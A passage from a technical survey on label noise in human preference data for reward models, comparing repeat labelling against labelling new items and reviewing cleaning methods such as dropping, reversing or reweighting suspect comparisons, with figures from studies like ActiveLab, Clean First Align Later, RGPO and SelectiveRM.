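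Asking the same user again, like any repeat labeling, works only if the flags pick out likely mistakes. A reward model trained on other people's choices will flag unusual tastes, so a model trained on the user's own earlier choices, as in skeptical learning, is a better source of flags once the user has made enough choices.

Asking someone other than the original annotator is useful when the preference depends on a fact. If a user prefers one answer about a medicine because it states a dose, an expert can check whether the dose is right. The developer should store the result separately from the preference, because the user may still prefer the style of the wrong answer.

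#### One scarce specialist

Forhad and Shi recommend repeats for fields with few experts, but repeats may help least when the annotator is skilled and consistent. Suppose a specialist mislabels 10% of items and gives the same answer 96% of the time when asked again. By the formula above, repeats expose only 0.04 / 0.20 = 20% of the errors. Not every specialist is so consistent, as the fingerprint examiners and Shvets's expert show, so it makes sense to start with about 50 hidden repeats, some weeks after the first answers. If only one or two answers change, the specialist's time is better spent on other work.

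The repeats also set a lower limit on the error rate. Every disagreement contains one wrong answer, so a specialist who changes 18% of their answers must be wrong at least 9% of the time on average. But a specialist who never changes an answer may still be wrong often.

Less skilled annotators can help decide which labels a specialist should re-check. Suppose the specialist is right 95% of the time, a generalist is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of the labels. The specialist is wrong on only about one in six of these, so the generalist's answers shouldn't replace the specialist's, but the disagreements contain four-fifths of the specialist's errors. The specialist can judge these items again without a hint and then read the generalist's reasons.

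None of this reveals mistakes that both of them make. Running a program or looking up a source can reveal some of these, and a second specialist can judge a sample of perhaps 100 items. If the two specialists disagree with each other much more often than the first specialist contradicts their own earlier judgments, personal views cause many of the errors, and the second specialist is worth paying for on important items.

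#### A crowd without trusted data

Here the developer should normally ask other annotators before returning to the first, and stop once one answer leads by two votes. It is still worth asking the first annotator again on a small sample, to measure how much more useful a second person's answer is. The difference may be small in preference data. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their answers, and different annotators in other studies disagreed on roughly 30% to 37% of comparisons. These studies differ in their tasks and in how they treat ties, so each project has to measure both rates on its own items.

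Annotators can also say when they want a second opinion. In the study by Piepkorn and colleagues, pathologists wanted one for 43% of cases. Getting second opinions only for these cases lowered the misclassification rate to 45.5%, achieving about three-quarters of the improvement from reviewing every case. Reviewing only the cases with a severe first diagnosis brought no improvement.

Agreement alone can't show whether annotators share the same mistakes. Suppose annotators agree with themselves 82% of the time and with each other 82% of the time. They may all hold correct views and slip 10% of the time, for an error rate of 10%. Or they may share a wrong view of 12.5% of the items and slip at the same rate, for an error rate of 20%. More labels from the same people won't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same agreement rates. People with different training may expose the shared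 mistake, but only a trusted answer can settle which group is right.

#### A crowd with some trusted data

The developer should use the first expert answers for gold questions and for a random sample of labels on which three annotators agreed. In the running example, about 1.5% of these labels are wrong if the annotators' views are independent, but about 12.6% are wrong if they all think alike. Auditing 100 such labels is enough to distinguish the two cases clearly, because it would find one or two errors in the first and about 13 in the second.

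If the audit finds few errors, weighted votes can settle most of the flagged labels, and the expert can focus on those where the vote is close. If it finds many errors on the same type of item, the expert should judge the flagged items of that type directly, even when the crowd agrees on them. The developer should also correct the instructions before buying more crowd labels for such items.

#### A partly dishonest crowd

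Asking dishonest annotators again helps little, since they can repeat a false answer. If they work together, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single answer. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators agree to give the wrong answer on certain comparisons, and the other 60 are right 80% of the time. On those comparisons, a randomly chosen annotator is right 48% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 47% of the time.

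Gold questions therefore have to come first. If they remove 36 of the 40 dishonest annotators and wrongly remove 3 of the 60 honest ones, a randomly chosen answer from the remaining annotators is right 75% of the time, and a vote of three is right 84% of the time. The order matters less if the dishonest annotators are few and act separately. With 10 random clickers among 100 annotators, a vote of three is still right 87% of the time, compared with 90% without them.

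Annotators who lie about only one topic are harder to catch, because they answer gold questions on other topics honestly. If someone could profit from false labels on a topic, as a company could when the model will describe its products, the developer needs hidden gold questions on that topic. An expert should also check a random sample of the topic's labels, including labels on which all annotators agreed.

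## Re-checking old labels or buying new ones

Each label a developer uses to re-check an old item leaves one fewer for new items. Suppose the budget allows 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 80% of the time. If each label goes to a different item, about 600 of the 3,000 items will be labelled wrong. If the developer collects up to three labels per item and stops once two agree, the budget covers only about 1,290 items, about 130 of them wrong. The second dataset is cleaner but less than half as large. Which one trains the better model depends on the model, the annotators and the size of the budget.

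### When a repeat beats a new item

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared getting repeat labels for old items with labeling new ones on 12 two-class datasets. They trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of simple questions, and simulated annotators who gave the wrong label at a fixed rate. On a mushroom dataset, repeat labels worked better when annotators were 60% accurate and the model already had 100 items. New items worked better when annotators were 80% accurate and the model had only 50 items. Each new item helps a lot when the model has very few. Repeat labels become more useful once another item adds little and many existing labels are wrong.

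In that test, a new item cost nothing apart from its label. Often somebody first has to take a photograph or run a laboratory test. If obtaining an item costs as much as ρ labels, an item with k labels costs

ρ + k

With ρ = 3, an item costs 4 with one label and 8 with five, so a developer who wants five labels per item gets half as many items, rather than the fifth as many they would get if items were free. At this price, with annotators who were 60% accurate, five labels per item gave better models than one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other, even though a majority vote of five raises label accuracy only from 60% to 68%. Repeated labelling also became more attractive as ρ rose when annotators were 80% accurate.

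#### Which items to repeat

It seems natural to repeat the items whose labels disagree most, but Sheng and colleagues found that this eventually does worse than giving every item another label in turn. The system keeps returning to a few divided items and never revisits an item whose labels are unanimous but wrong. They replaced disagreement with an estimate of the chance that the majority is wrong, which assumes no knowledge of the annotators' accuracy:

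| Labels so far | Share of minority labels | Estimated chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0% | 6.3% |
| 2–1 | 33% | 31.3% |
| 5–0 | 0% | 1.6% |
| 600–400 | 40% | almost 0% |

The estimate can still be too optimistic. If annotators are only 60% accurate, a 3–0 vote is wrong 23% of the time. The researchers therefore added a second score, which is high when a group of decision trees trained on the labels gives the two classes similar probabilities. Their best method multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so an item ranks high only if both its labels and the model's predictions are uncertain.

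| How the system chose items to repeat | Average model accuracy, annotators 60% accurate |
|---|---|
| Each item in turn | 73.7% |
| Doubt about the labels | 76.4% |
| Doubt of the model | 78.8% |
| Both | 79.5% |

The combined score beat taking turns on every dataset. The model's uncertainty alone was less reliable, and with 80% accurate annotators it no longer improved the labels more than taking turns did. This fits the finding on active label cleaning that an ordinary active-learning score corrects fewer errors. All the items already had three labels, so the comparison shows which old items to relabel, but not whether buying labels for new items would have been a better use of the money.

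### Model flexibility, annotator accuracy and budget

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) studied when labelling an item again improves the trained model more than labelling a new one. Their system collected up to three, five or seven labels per item, stopping once further labels could not change the majority. The simulated annotators were all equally accurate and erred independently. New items were free, and the system picked them at random. With annotators who were 55% accurate and a budget of labels equal to half the dataset's size, re-labelling improved the model on only five of 12 public datasets.

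#### Flexibility

Those five datasets had at least 100 features per item, while the other seven had at most 60. The model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, so having more features makes it more flexible. The researchers explain why flexibility matters with the example of a model that learns to judge from people's ages whether they are senior citizens. If the model can only choose one cut-off age, a few wrong labels hardly move it, and extra people near the age of 65 help to place the cut-off precisely. If the model can divide the ages into any number of ranges, it can create a range for each wrong label and will repeat those errors on new people.

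The VC dimension is a common measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of items that a model can fit whatever their labels are, and for logistic regression it equals the number of features plus one. The researchers calculated upper limits on the model's error for a budget of 1,000 labels. As the VC dimension rose, the lowest limit came from labeling fewer items more times each. For very flexible models, repeated labeling gave the lowest limit even when annotators were 90% accurate.

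Simulations with 500 labels and 75% accurate annotators gave the same result. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which both draw a simple boundary here, did best with one label per example. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with repeated labels, and deeper trees gained more than shallow ones. On the 12 public datasets, a decision tree also nearly always benefited from re-labelling, but it was less accurate than logistic regression. A developer with noisy labels may therefore gain more from a simpler model than from a second round of labelling.

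#### Annotator accuracy

One might expect repeats to help most when annotators are very inaccurate. But if annotators are barely better than chance, a few more votes are barely better too. If annotators are nearly perfect, there is little left to correct. The gain in label accuracy is largest in between, as the formula for majority votes shows:

| Accuracy of one annotator | Gain from three votes | Gain from seven votes |
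|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 65% | 6.8 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 9.4 points | 17.9 points |
| 90% | 7.2 points | 9.7 points |

Lin and colleagues report that the benefit to label accuracy from three, five and seven votes peaks when annotators are between 73% and 79% accurate. These figures cover only the labels, and the model also has fewer items to train on when the budget goes to extra votes. In simulations with decision trees and 500 labels, the model gained most from up to five or seven votes when annotators were 65% accurate, and from up to three votes at some accuracy between 65% and 75%.

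#### Budget

In the simulations, re-labelling became less attractive as the budget grew. For decision trees with 50 features, re-labelling was better with small budgets, but labelling each item once overtook it at about 60,000 labels when annotators were 75% accurate and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. The crossover came later at 75% because repeats improve labels most when annotators are moderately accurate. With excellent annotators, single labels were better at every budget.

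The explanation is that a model trained on many similar items in effect takes a vote among them. Random errors on these items cancel out, much as they would in repeated labels for one item, and the model also sees more variety. The error limit that Lin and colleagues use implies that, apart from logarithmic factors, n items with a share ξ of wrong labels are worth about

n(1 − 2ξ)²

items with correct labels. For the 3,000 single labels above, this gives 3,000 × 0.6² = 1,080. For the 1,290 cleaner items it gives about 810, so the larger dataset wins despite its 600 errors. With a small budget the formula is misleading, because a flexible model memorises wrong labels when there are too few similar items to outvote them.

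Sheng and colleagues found that repeat labels become more useful relative to labels on new items once the model has enough items, while Lin and colleagues found that they eventually become less useful again. Both results can hold if new items matter most at the very start, repeat labels help for a while, and single labels work better once there is enough data for errors to cancel. Sheng and colleagues' mushroom test stopped at around 5,000 labels, so it would have missed a later switch back to single labels.

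As with votes, consistent errors don't cancel, however many labels the developer buys.

### When annotators differ in accuracy

Lin and colleagues expected repeat labels to be worth more when some annotators are better than others, because overlapping labels show who is reliable. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) presents a way to estimate reliability without overlap. The method trains a model on the single labels, measures how often each annotator matches the model's predictions, and then retrains the model with more weight on the labels of reliable annotators. It requires each annotator to label many items.

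For questions with two answers, they also derived a limit on the model's extra error. With a fixed total number of labels and r labels per item, it is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where β is the average probability that an item's labels still leave on the wrong answer. A second or third label reduces β, but √r rises because the developer can afford fewer items. If all annotators are equally accurate, the formula gives these values, where lower is better:

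| Annotator accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |

This is why the researchers recommend single labels when annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. The threshold comes from a worst-case limit, and in their experiments single labels worked better even when annotators were much less accurate. In one simulation with ten classes of photographs, only a fifth of the annotators were always right and the rest guessed, but one label per photograph gave the best model. A version of Dawid and Skene's method, which needs annotators to label the same items in order to judge their accuracy, did better with five labels per item than with one.

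They repeated the comparison with real crowd labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers marked the objects they saw. With 35,000 annotations, they tried between one and seven per photograph, and one per photograph was again best.

### A test with language tasks

Most of these studies simulated their annotators. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, drew labels from those that real annotators had given, and compared four ways of preparing training data for language tasks. Three of them used 12,000 labels. The fourth ignored the budget and gave 12,000 items the best available label, usually a majority of all annotators. The researchers trained up to three models per task, the largest with 750 million parameters. The table shows the average scores:

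| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them with two extra labels | 12,000 items, best available label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Logical inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Single labels beat three labels per item for every model and task. Targeted re-labelling did slightly better than single labels, by at most 0.7 points. That lead could be chance, because results varied by about 0.5 to 4.5 points between repetitions of the same experiment, depending on the task. The possible gain was also small, since even the best available labels added only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

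To find doubtful labels, the system trained a model, stopped training before the model began to memorise errors, and selected the labels the model fitted worst. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the selected labels differed from the best available label. When the researchers re-labelled 1,000 random items instead, the one model they tested did worse on all four tasks than with single labels alone. A developer who can't pick out likely errors should therefore spend the money on new items. Reserving more of the budget for re-labelling might help if the selection is good, because 8,000 items with 2,000 re-labelled gave the best result on the sentiment task.

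### Choosing between old and new items

A system can decide before each purchase whether to get another label for an old item or label a new one, instead of fixing the division in advance. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) gave this approach its name and showed that the usual active learning methods fail in this setting.

#### Why uncertainty sampling gets stuck

Uncertainty sampling selects the item for which the model's prediction is least certain and requests a label for it. This works as long as the system chooses only among unlabelled items. If it can also choose labelled ones, the least certain item may be a borderline message that already has two "safe" labels. A third label can't change the majority, so the training data and the model stay the same. The message is still the least certain item, so the system selects it again, possibly forever, while useful items go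 unlabelled.

The researchers tried a weighted average of the model's uncertainty and the uncertainty of the existing labels. A high weight on label uncertainty discourages re-labelling, even where annotators disagree, because an item with no labels has the most uncertain label possible. With enough weight, the system never re-labels anything. The best weight in their main simulation was only 0.1, and they found the best weight for other data hard to predict.

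#### Impact sampling

Their alternative, impact sampling, estimates how much a new label could change the model. For each candidate item, the system

1. trains the model on the current labels,
2. trains it again as if the next label were "safe", and again as if it were "unsafe",
3. counts how many predictions on a sample of items change in each case.

The system then buys a label for the item with the largest impact. One version averages the changes that the two possible labels would cause, weighted by each label's probability. But a model trained on noisy labels may give too low a probability to the label that would correct it. For old items, the researchers therefore got better results by using the larger of the two changes.

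A system that looked only one label ahead would never start to correct some errors. If two annotators have wrongly called a message safe, for example, one "unsafe" label leaves the majority at 2–1 and has no impact. The researchers' remedy, which they call pseudo-lookahead, is to calculate the impact of changing the majority and divide it by the number of labels needed to change it. Suppose that calling the message unsafe would change 6% of predictions and take three more labels. Each label then counts for 2%, more than labeling a new item that would change 1%.

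In simulations with 90 features, 1,000 labels and 75% accurate annotators, impact sampling with both additions clearly beat the other methods. With 10 features, all methods did about equally well. In two further tests with labels from real annotators, impact sampling was significantly better on 2,000 sentences that might state where someone was born, but its lead on photographs of galaxies could have been due to chance.

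The main obstacle is computation. Choosing 1,000 labels for the sentences took more than seven hours, or about 26 seconds per choice, even though the researchers compared only seven candidates at a time. A person needs roughly that long to give the label. That test used a simple logistic regression, and retraining a large reward model twice for every candidate would be impractical.

### ActiveLab

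Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, avoid most of this retraining by scoring a whole batch of old and new items with one model. Their method extends CROWDLAB, which combines annotators' labels with a classifier's prediction. The item with the lowest score gets the next label:

score of an old item = (w_M × m + w̄/K + Σ w_j × a_j) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ w_j)

score of a new item = (w_M × m + w̄/K) / (w_M + w̄)

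Here m is the classifier's probability for the answer that currently seems best, and a_j is the probability that annotator j's label gives to that answer. The weights w represent the estimated trustworthiness of the classifier and each annotator, w̄ is the average annotator's weight, and K is the number of classes. The term w̄/K has the same effect as adding an annotator of average weight who gives every class equal probability, and it matters most when an item has few labels.

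With two classes, a classifier weight of 0.9, annotator weights of 0.5 and annotators who are right 90% of the time, the formulas give these scores:

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Old, six labels split 3–3, classifier 60% sure | 0.52 |
| New, classifier 60% sure | 0.56 |
| Old, one "unsafe" label, classifier 90% sure of "safe" | 0.58 |
| New, classifier 90% sure | 0.76 |
| Old, one label, classifier 90% sure of the same answer | 0.79 |

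If the classifier contradicts a label, the system re-checks that label before buying one for an easy new item. It leaves a label alone if the classifier confirms it. Goh and Mueller intend the extra term to favour items with few labels over items whose labels are hopelessly divided, but in this example the item with a 3–3 split still comes first. On a question of taste, the system could keep buying labels even though none will settle the disagreement.

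Goh and Mueller tested whether re-labelling is worthwhile on sensor data from a robot that follows walls. The model, a collection of decision trees, started with 500 labelled items and could draw on 1,500 new ones. One system bought labels only for new items, choosing those the model was least sure of, while ActiveLab could also choose old items. ActiveLab did at least as well at every noise rate, and its advantage grew as the noise rate rose. Goh and Mueller conclude that re-labelling is vital when more than about 20% of labels are wrong. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) also found that repeated labels matter more as noise rises, in tests on handwritten digits with artificial errors.

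The 20% threshold comes from one small dataset with simulated, random errors. The two conditions also selected items by different rules, so part of ActiveLab's lead may come from choosing better new items. Goh and Mueller say their result contradicts the 2014 study, but they used a flexible model and a small budget, the conditions in which that study found repeat labels most useful. The 2014 study also relabeled items regardless of how doubtful their labels were, whereas ActiveLab targets likely errors.

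### More comparisons or more judgements per comparison

For a reward model, the choice is between having annotators judge more pairs of responses and collecting more judgements on each pair. Most of the results above come from much smaller classifiers, and they conflict. A reward model is a large neural network that can memorise wrong labels, which is a reason to collect repeat judgements. But it usually starts from a language model that already represents text well, so it may need less data to find the general pattern. In Chen, Yu and Bowman's tests, which included two such pre-trained models, model size made little difference to which method worked better.

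Cost mostly favours labelling new pairs over re-checking old ones. A language model can write two short responses cheaply, and an annotator has to read them whether the pair is new or old. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's language models of that name, says its developers chose simple two-way comparisons mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible. Re-checking looks better when prompts are scarce or responses are expensive to produce, as with long research reports.

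More pairs do not always help, though. When the Skywork researchers added 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial data, the reward model hardly improved.

ActiveLab's threshold is hard to apply to preferences because much of the disagreement between annotators is honest, and more judgements can measure honest disagreement but not remove it. Typical agreement rates on preference data would suggest a noise rate of about 20%, near the point where re-labelling becomes important, only if all disagreement were error. Reward models may also fail to learn how much annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models either on majority labels or on every annotator's label separately. Both kinds scored the two responses about as far apart on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A developer who buys extra judgements to represent minority views therefore also needs a training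 method that uses them.

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 that train reward models on more pairs and on more judgements per pair, at the same cost, turned up none. Several come close:

- *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a whole panel of annotators will answer from a few of their labels. Spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. A second additional label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.
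- *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends more effort per comparison when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons when they are cheap. But the extra effort consists of choosing the best of several responses, not of asking more people.
- *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) varies the price of less reliable labels. With one training method and a budget of $65, accuracy was 75% when such labels cost a cent each and 54% when they cost 50 cents. At $4,097 it was 86% at either price, so cheap labels mattered only while money was short.
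- *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human preference data with data that models generate. Synthetic data did well at low cost but soon stopped helping, and human data needed more than ten times the budget to match it on helpfulness. The trained models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

New labels should go mainly to pairs on which the model is unsure, and re-checks to pairs with a strongly negative reward gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model learns little from a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that annotators prefer the first response. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 when p is 0.9.

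Test data need different treatment, because a model can't average out errors in the labels used to evaluate it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many people should rate each item when researchers compare systems. Once the analysis accounted for the same people rating many items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in a conversation safety dataset and from 9 to 20 in a toxic language dataset.

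MultiPref has four judgements per pair, so a developer could use it to run the missing experiment. They could train one reward model on a single judgement of every pair and another on all four judgements of a quarter of the pairs, then test both on pairs held out from both training sets. The comparison would have to include the cost of ties. *ResponseRank* leaves ties out of training, and they make up about 26% of the judgements it draws on. A developer who did the same after buying one judgement per pair could not train on about a quarter of the pairs.

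## What cleaning preference data does to the trained model

A developer who doubts a comparison can act without buying a new label. They can drop the comparison, reverse it so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one, or give it less weight in training. If there is money left, they can ask a person to judge it again. Each treatment assumes something different about the flagged comparison:

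| Treatment | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | The remaining data covers similar cases | Rare cases and minority tastes disappear |
| Reverse | The rejected response really is better | Each false alarm becomes a new error |
| Less weight | The doubt matches the chance of error | A wrong label still pulls the wrong way, only more weakly |
| Ask a person | This person will judge better than the first label did | The person repeats a shared mistake |

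In the running example, 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the system flags 100 labels. The formula n(1 − 2ξ)², from Lin and colleagues' error limit, shows roughly how many correct labels the set is worth after each treatment:

| Treatment of the 100 flagged labels | If 50 of them are wrong | If 80 of them are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 360 | 360 |
| Reverse | 360 | 518 |
| Drop | 400 | 484 |
| Another annotator re-labels | 436 | 518 |
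| Expert re-labels | 476 | 563 |

Reversing flagged labels works better than dropping them once more than about 67% of them are wrong. None of the language models in the earlier flagging tests reached that precision across all their flags. The formula also overstates the benefit of reversing, because it assumes that every comparison has a right answer, but neither order is right when both responses are bad.

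### Thirteen automatic cleaning methods

The broadest test of automatic cleaning is by Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*. They compared 13 methods, which combine eight ways of choosing comparisons with one or two treatments:

| Method | What it flags | Treatments tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Comparisons where GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Remove, reverse |
| Reward gap | The 10% to 40% of comparisons with the lowest average gap across eight models | Remove, reverse |
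| Committee majority | Comparisons where at least four of six public reward models prefer the rejected response | Remove, reverse |
| Whole committee | Comparisons where all six do | Remove, reverse |
| Difficulty gap | Comparisons where the prompt makes the chosen response much more predictable than the rejected one | Remove, reverse |
| Difficulty | Chosen responses that the prompt makes very predictable, or doesn't help to predict at all | Remove |
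| Complexity tags | All but the 6,000 most complex prompts | Remove |
| Diversity tags | All but 6,000 varied prompts | Remove |

They applied each method to four datasets: HH, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback (where GPT-4 scored the responses) and PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons that people and language models labelled together). They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to imitate the chosen responses, and trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

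A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the results. In the table, the first number is the average score after removing the flagged comparisons, and the second is the score after reversing them.

| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
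| Whole committee | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| Difficulty | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Complexity tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Diversity tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

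Removing flagged comparisons worked better than reversing them in 16 of the 20 head-to-head tests. Removing them also beat no cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, while reversing them did so in only three, one of them by a very small margin. Removing the comparisons that a majority of the committee disputed was the best method on every dataset.

Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Reversing the label would not fix these prompts. They also found that GPT-4o and the committee differed mostly on pairs whose responses were similar in quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one and kept the comparison about half the time, while the committee was more likely to remove it.

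As a second measure, GPT-4o judged how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied against the model trained on the original data, over 200 prompts. When cleaning meant removing the labels that a majority of the committee flagged, the model won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Counting ties as successes inflates these rates. If 20% of contests end in a tie, two equally good models each score 60%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained with the flagged labels flipped instead of removed still won or tied 55% of the time, although its average reward had halved.

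#### Does the gain come from removing errors?

The complexity method doesn't use the labels. It kept 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of HH, but raised the average reward on that dataset from 6.00 to 6.72. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better prompts or shorter training. A control that removes comparisons at random would help separate these explanations, but the 13 methods don't include one.

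The PKU-SafeRLHF results are also hard to explain. The comparisons that the whole committee disputes are a subset of those that the majority disputes. Yet removing the smaller group cut the average reward to 3.27, and removing the larger group raised it to 8.48. Each condition has only one reported value, so we can't tell how much of this is chance. Some indication comes from the reward-gap method on HH, where removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data produced rewards of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. These results are too uneven to establish the best share to remove, though Yeh and Li place it between 20% and 30%.

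The winning method raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and four datasets. Across five base models, it raised the average reward in all ten tests on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so a developer can't assume that it will help on a new dataset.

### Where reversing has worked

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports the opposite result. Training on the 20% of comparisons with the lowest average reward gap, which it calls preference strength, made the reward model worse on test data, and reversing their labels made it better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found the same at a larger scale. Reversing comparisons that had failed its checks and adding them back improved the reward model at every stage. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks without the reversed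 comparisons and 88.6 with them, although the second version also had more data.

One likely reason for the conflict is that the researchers trained different kinds of models. Both of these projects trained reward models, which only have to learn which response is better, while Yeh and Li trained language models to write like the chosen responses. If both responses are poor, reversing the label just gives the language model a different poor response to imitate. It also matters how many of the reversed labels were actually wrong, and the Skywork team used a reward model trained on human-verified comparisons to help decide which ones to reverse.

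The treatments can also be combined. *Preference VLM* (2025) starts with labels from a vision-language model. It keeps those that fit the reward model's prediction, reverses those that strongly contradict it, and sends the uncertain ones to people. This saves human effort, but nobody checks the labels on which the two models confidently agree or disagree.

### Weighting by annotator reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) works from the annotators' own disagreements, so no model has to decide which label is suspicious. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), first runs Dawid and Skene's procedure with a tie as a third possible answer. RGPO then drops the comparisons whose probable answer is a tie and weights the others by how well the reliable annotators agree:

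s = 1 − H, where H = −P(A) log₂ P(A) − P(B) log₂ P(B)

weight = (tanh(s/λ) + 1) / 2

P(A) is the share of votes for A, weighted by each annotator's reliability and excluding ties. Suppose annotators with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 choose A, and one with 0.5 chooses B. P(A) is then 0.72 and s is 0.15. With λ = 1, the weight is 0.57, while a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88. The weight can't fall below 0.5, so an evenly split comparison still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

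The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using DPO and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores and slightly lowered the other four. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them in models trained with SimPO.

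Some of the largest gains repaired damage done by the training. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama 3's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%. With DPO on the same data, RGPO raised the rate from 35.0% to 36.7%, still no better than before training.

The researchers also tested the parts separately, training Llama 3 on MultiPref with DPO:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
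|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Comparisons with low annotator confidence removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights without inferred answers | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred answers without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from inferring the answers, which also left less data. The method classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties and dropped them, up from 12% with equal votes. The weights alone did little. Using the raw value of s as the weight, which penalises disagreement far more heavily, gave no improvement over ordinary DPO. The researchers suspect that such low weights make the whole training signal too weak.

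HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so RGPO used each rating's position in the record in place of an annotator ID. Ratings in the same position may come from several people, which makes the reliability scores for that dataset doubtful.

### Leaving the least consistent labels unmatched

In May 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, proposed a reward model that ignores suspicious labels while it trains. The method, SelectiveRM, scores single responses instead of comparing pairs. In each round it takes these steps:

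1. Convert every response into an embedding z and predict its score r̂.
2. Calculate the cost of matching the recorded label r of response i to the predicted score of response j: cost = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + loss(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ).
3. Find the cheapest set of matches that covers only a share κ of the data.
4. Train the model on those matches and ignore the rest.

Two responses are a good match only if their meanings are similar and the label on one fits the model's score for the other. Suppose an annotator marked a response as helpful, but the model gives low scores to it and to all similar responses. Similar responses are a poor match for the label because their scores are too low, and high-scoring responses are a poor match because their meanings are too different, so the label stays unmatched. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the estimated noise rate, so an estimate of 20% leaves out a fifth of the data.

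To test this, they sorted the ratings in three datasets into two classes and reversed 20% of the training labels. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) on unaltered test labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of the other methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

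The method clearly improves on ordinary training, but only slightly on the best competing method. Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the content of each response, yet they describe their artificial errors only by a fixed rate for each class, which makes the test easier than one with real feedback. They acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow a pattern.

They then used the reward models to train language models and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the safety of the answers. For Qwen2.5, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a set of prompts designed to elicit toxic text. For Llama 2, it rose from 95.3% to 96.5% on HarmBench and from 78.4% to 82.0% on the toxicity prompts.

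### Where the 39% noise rate comes from

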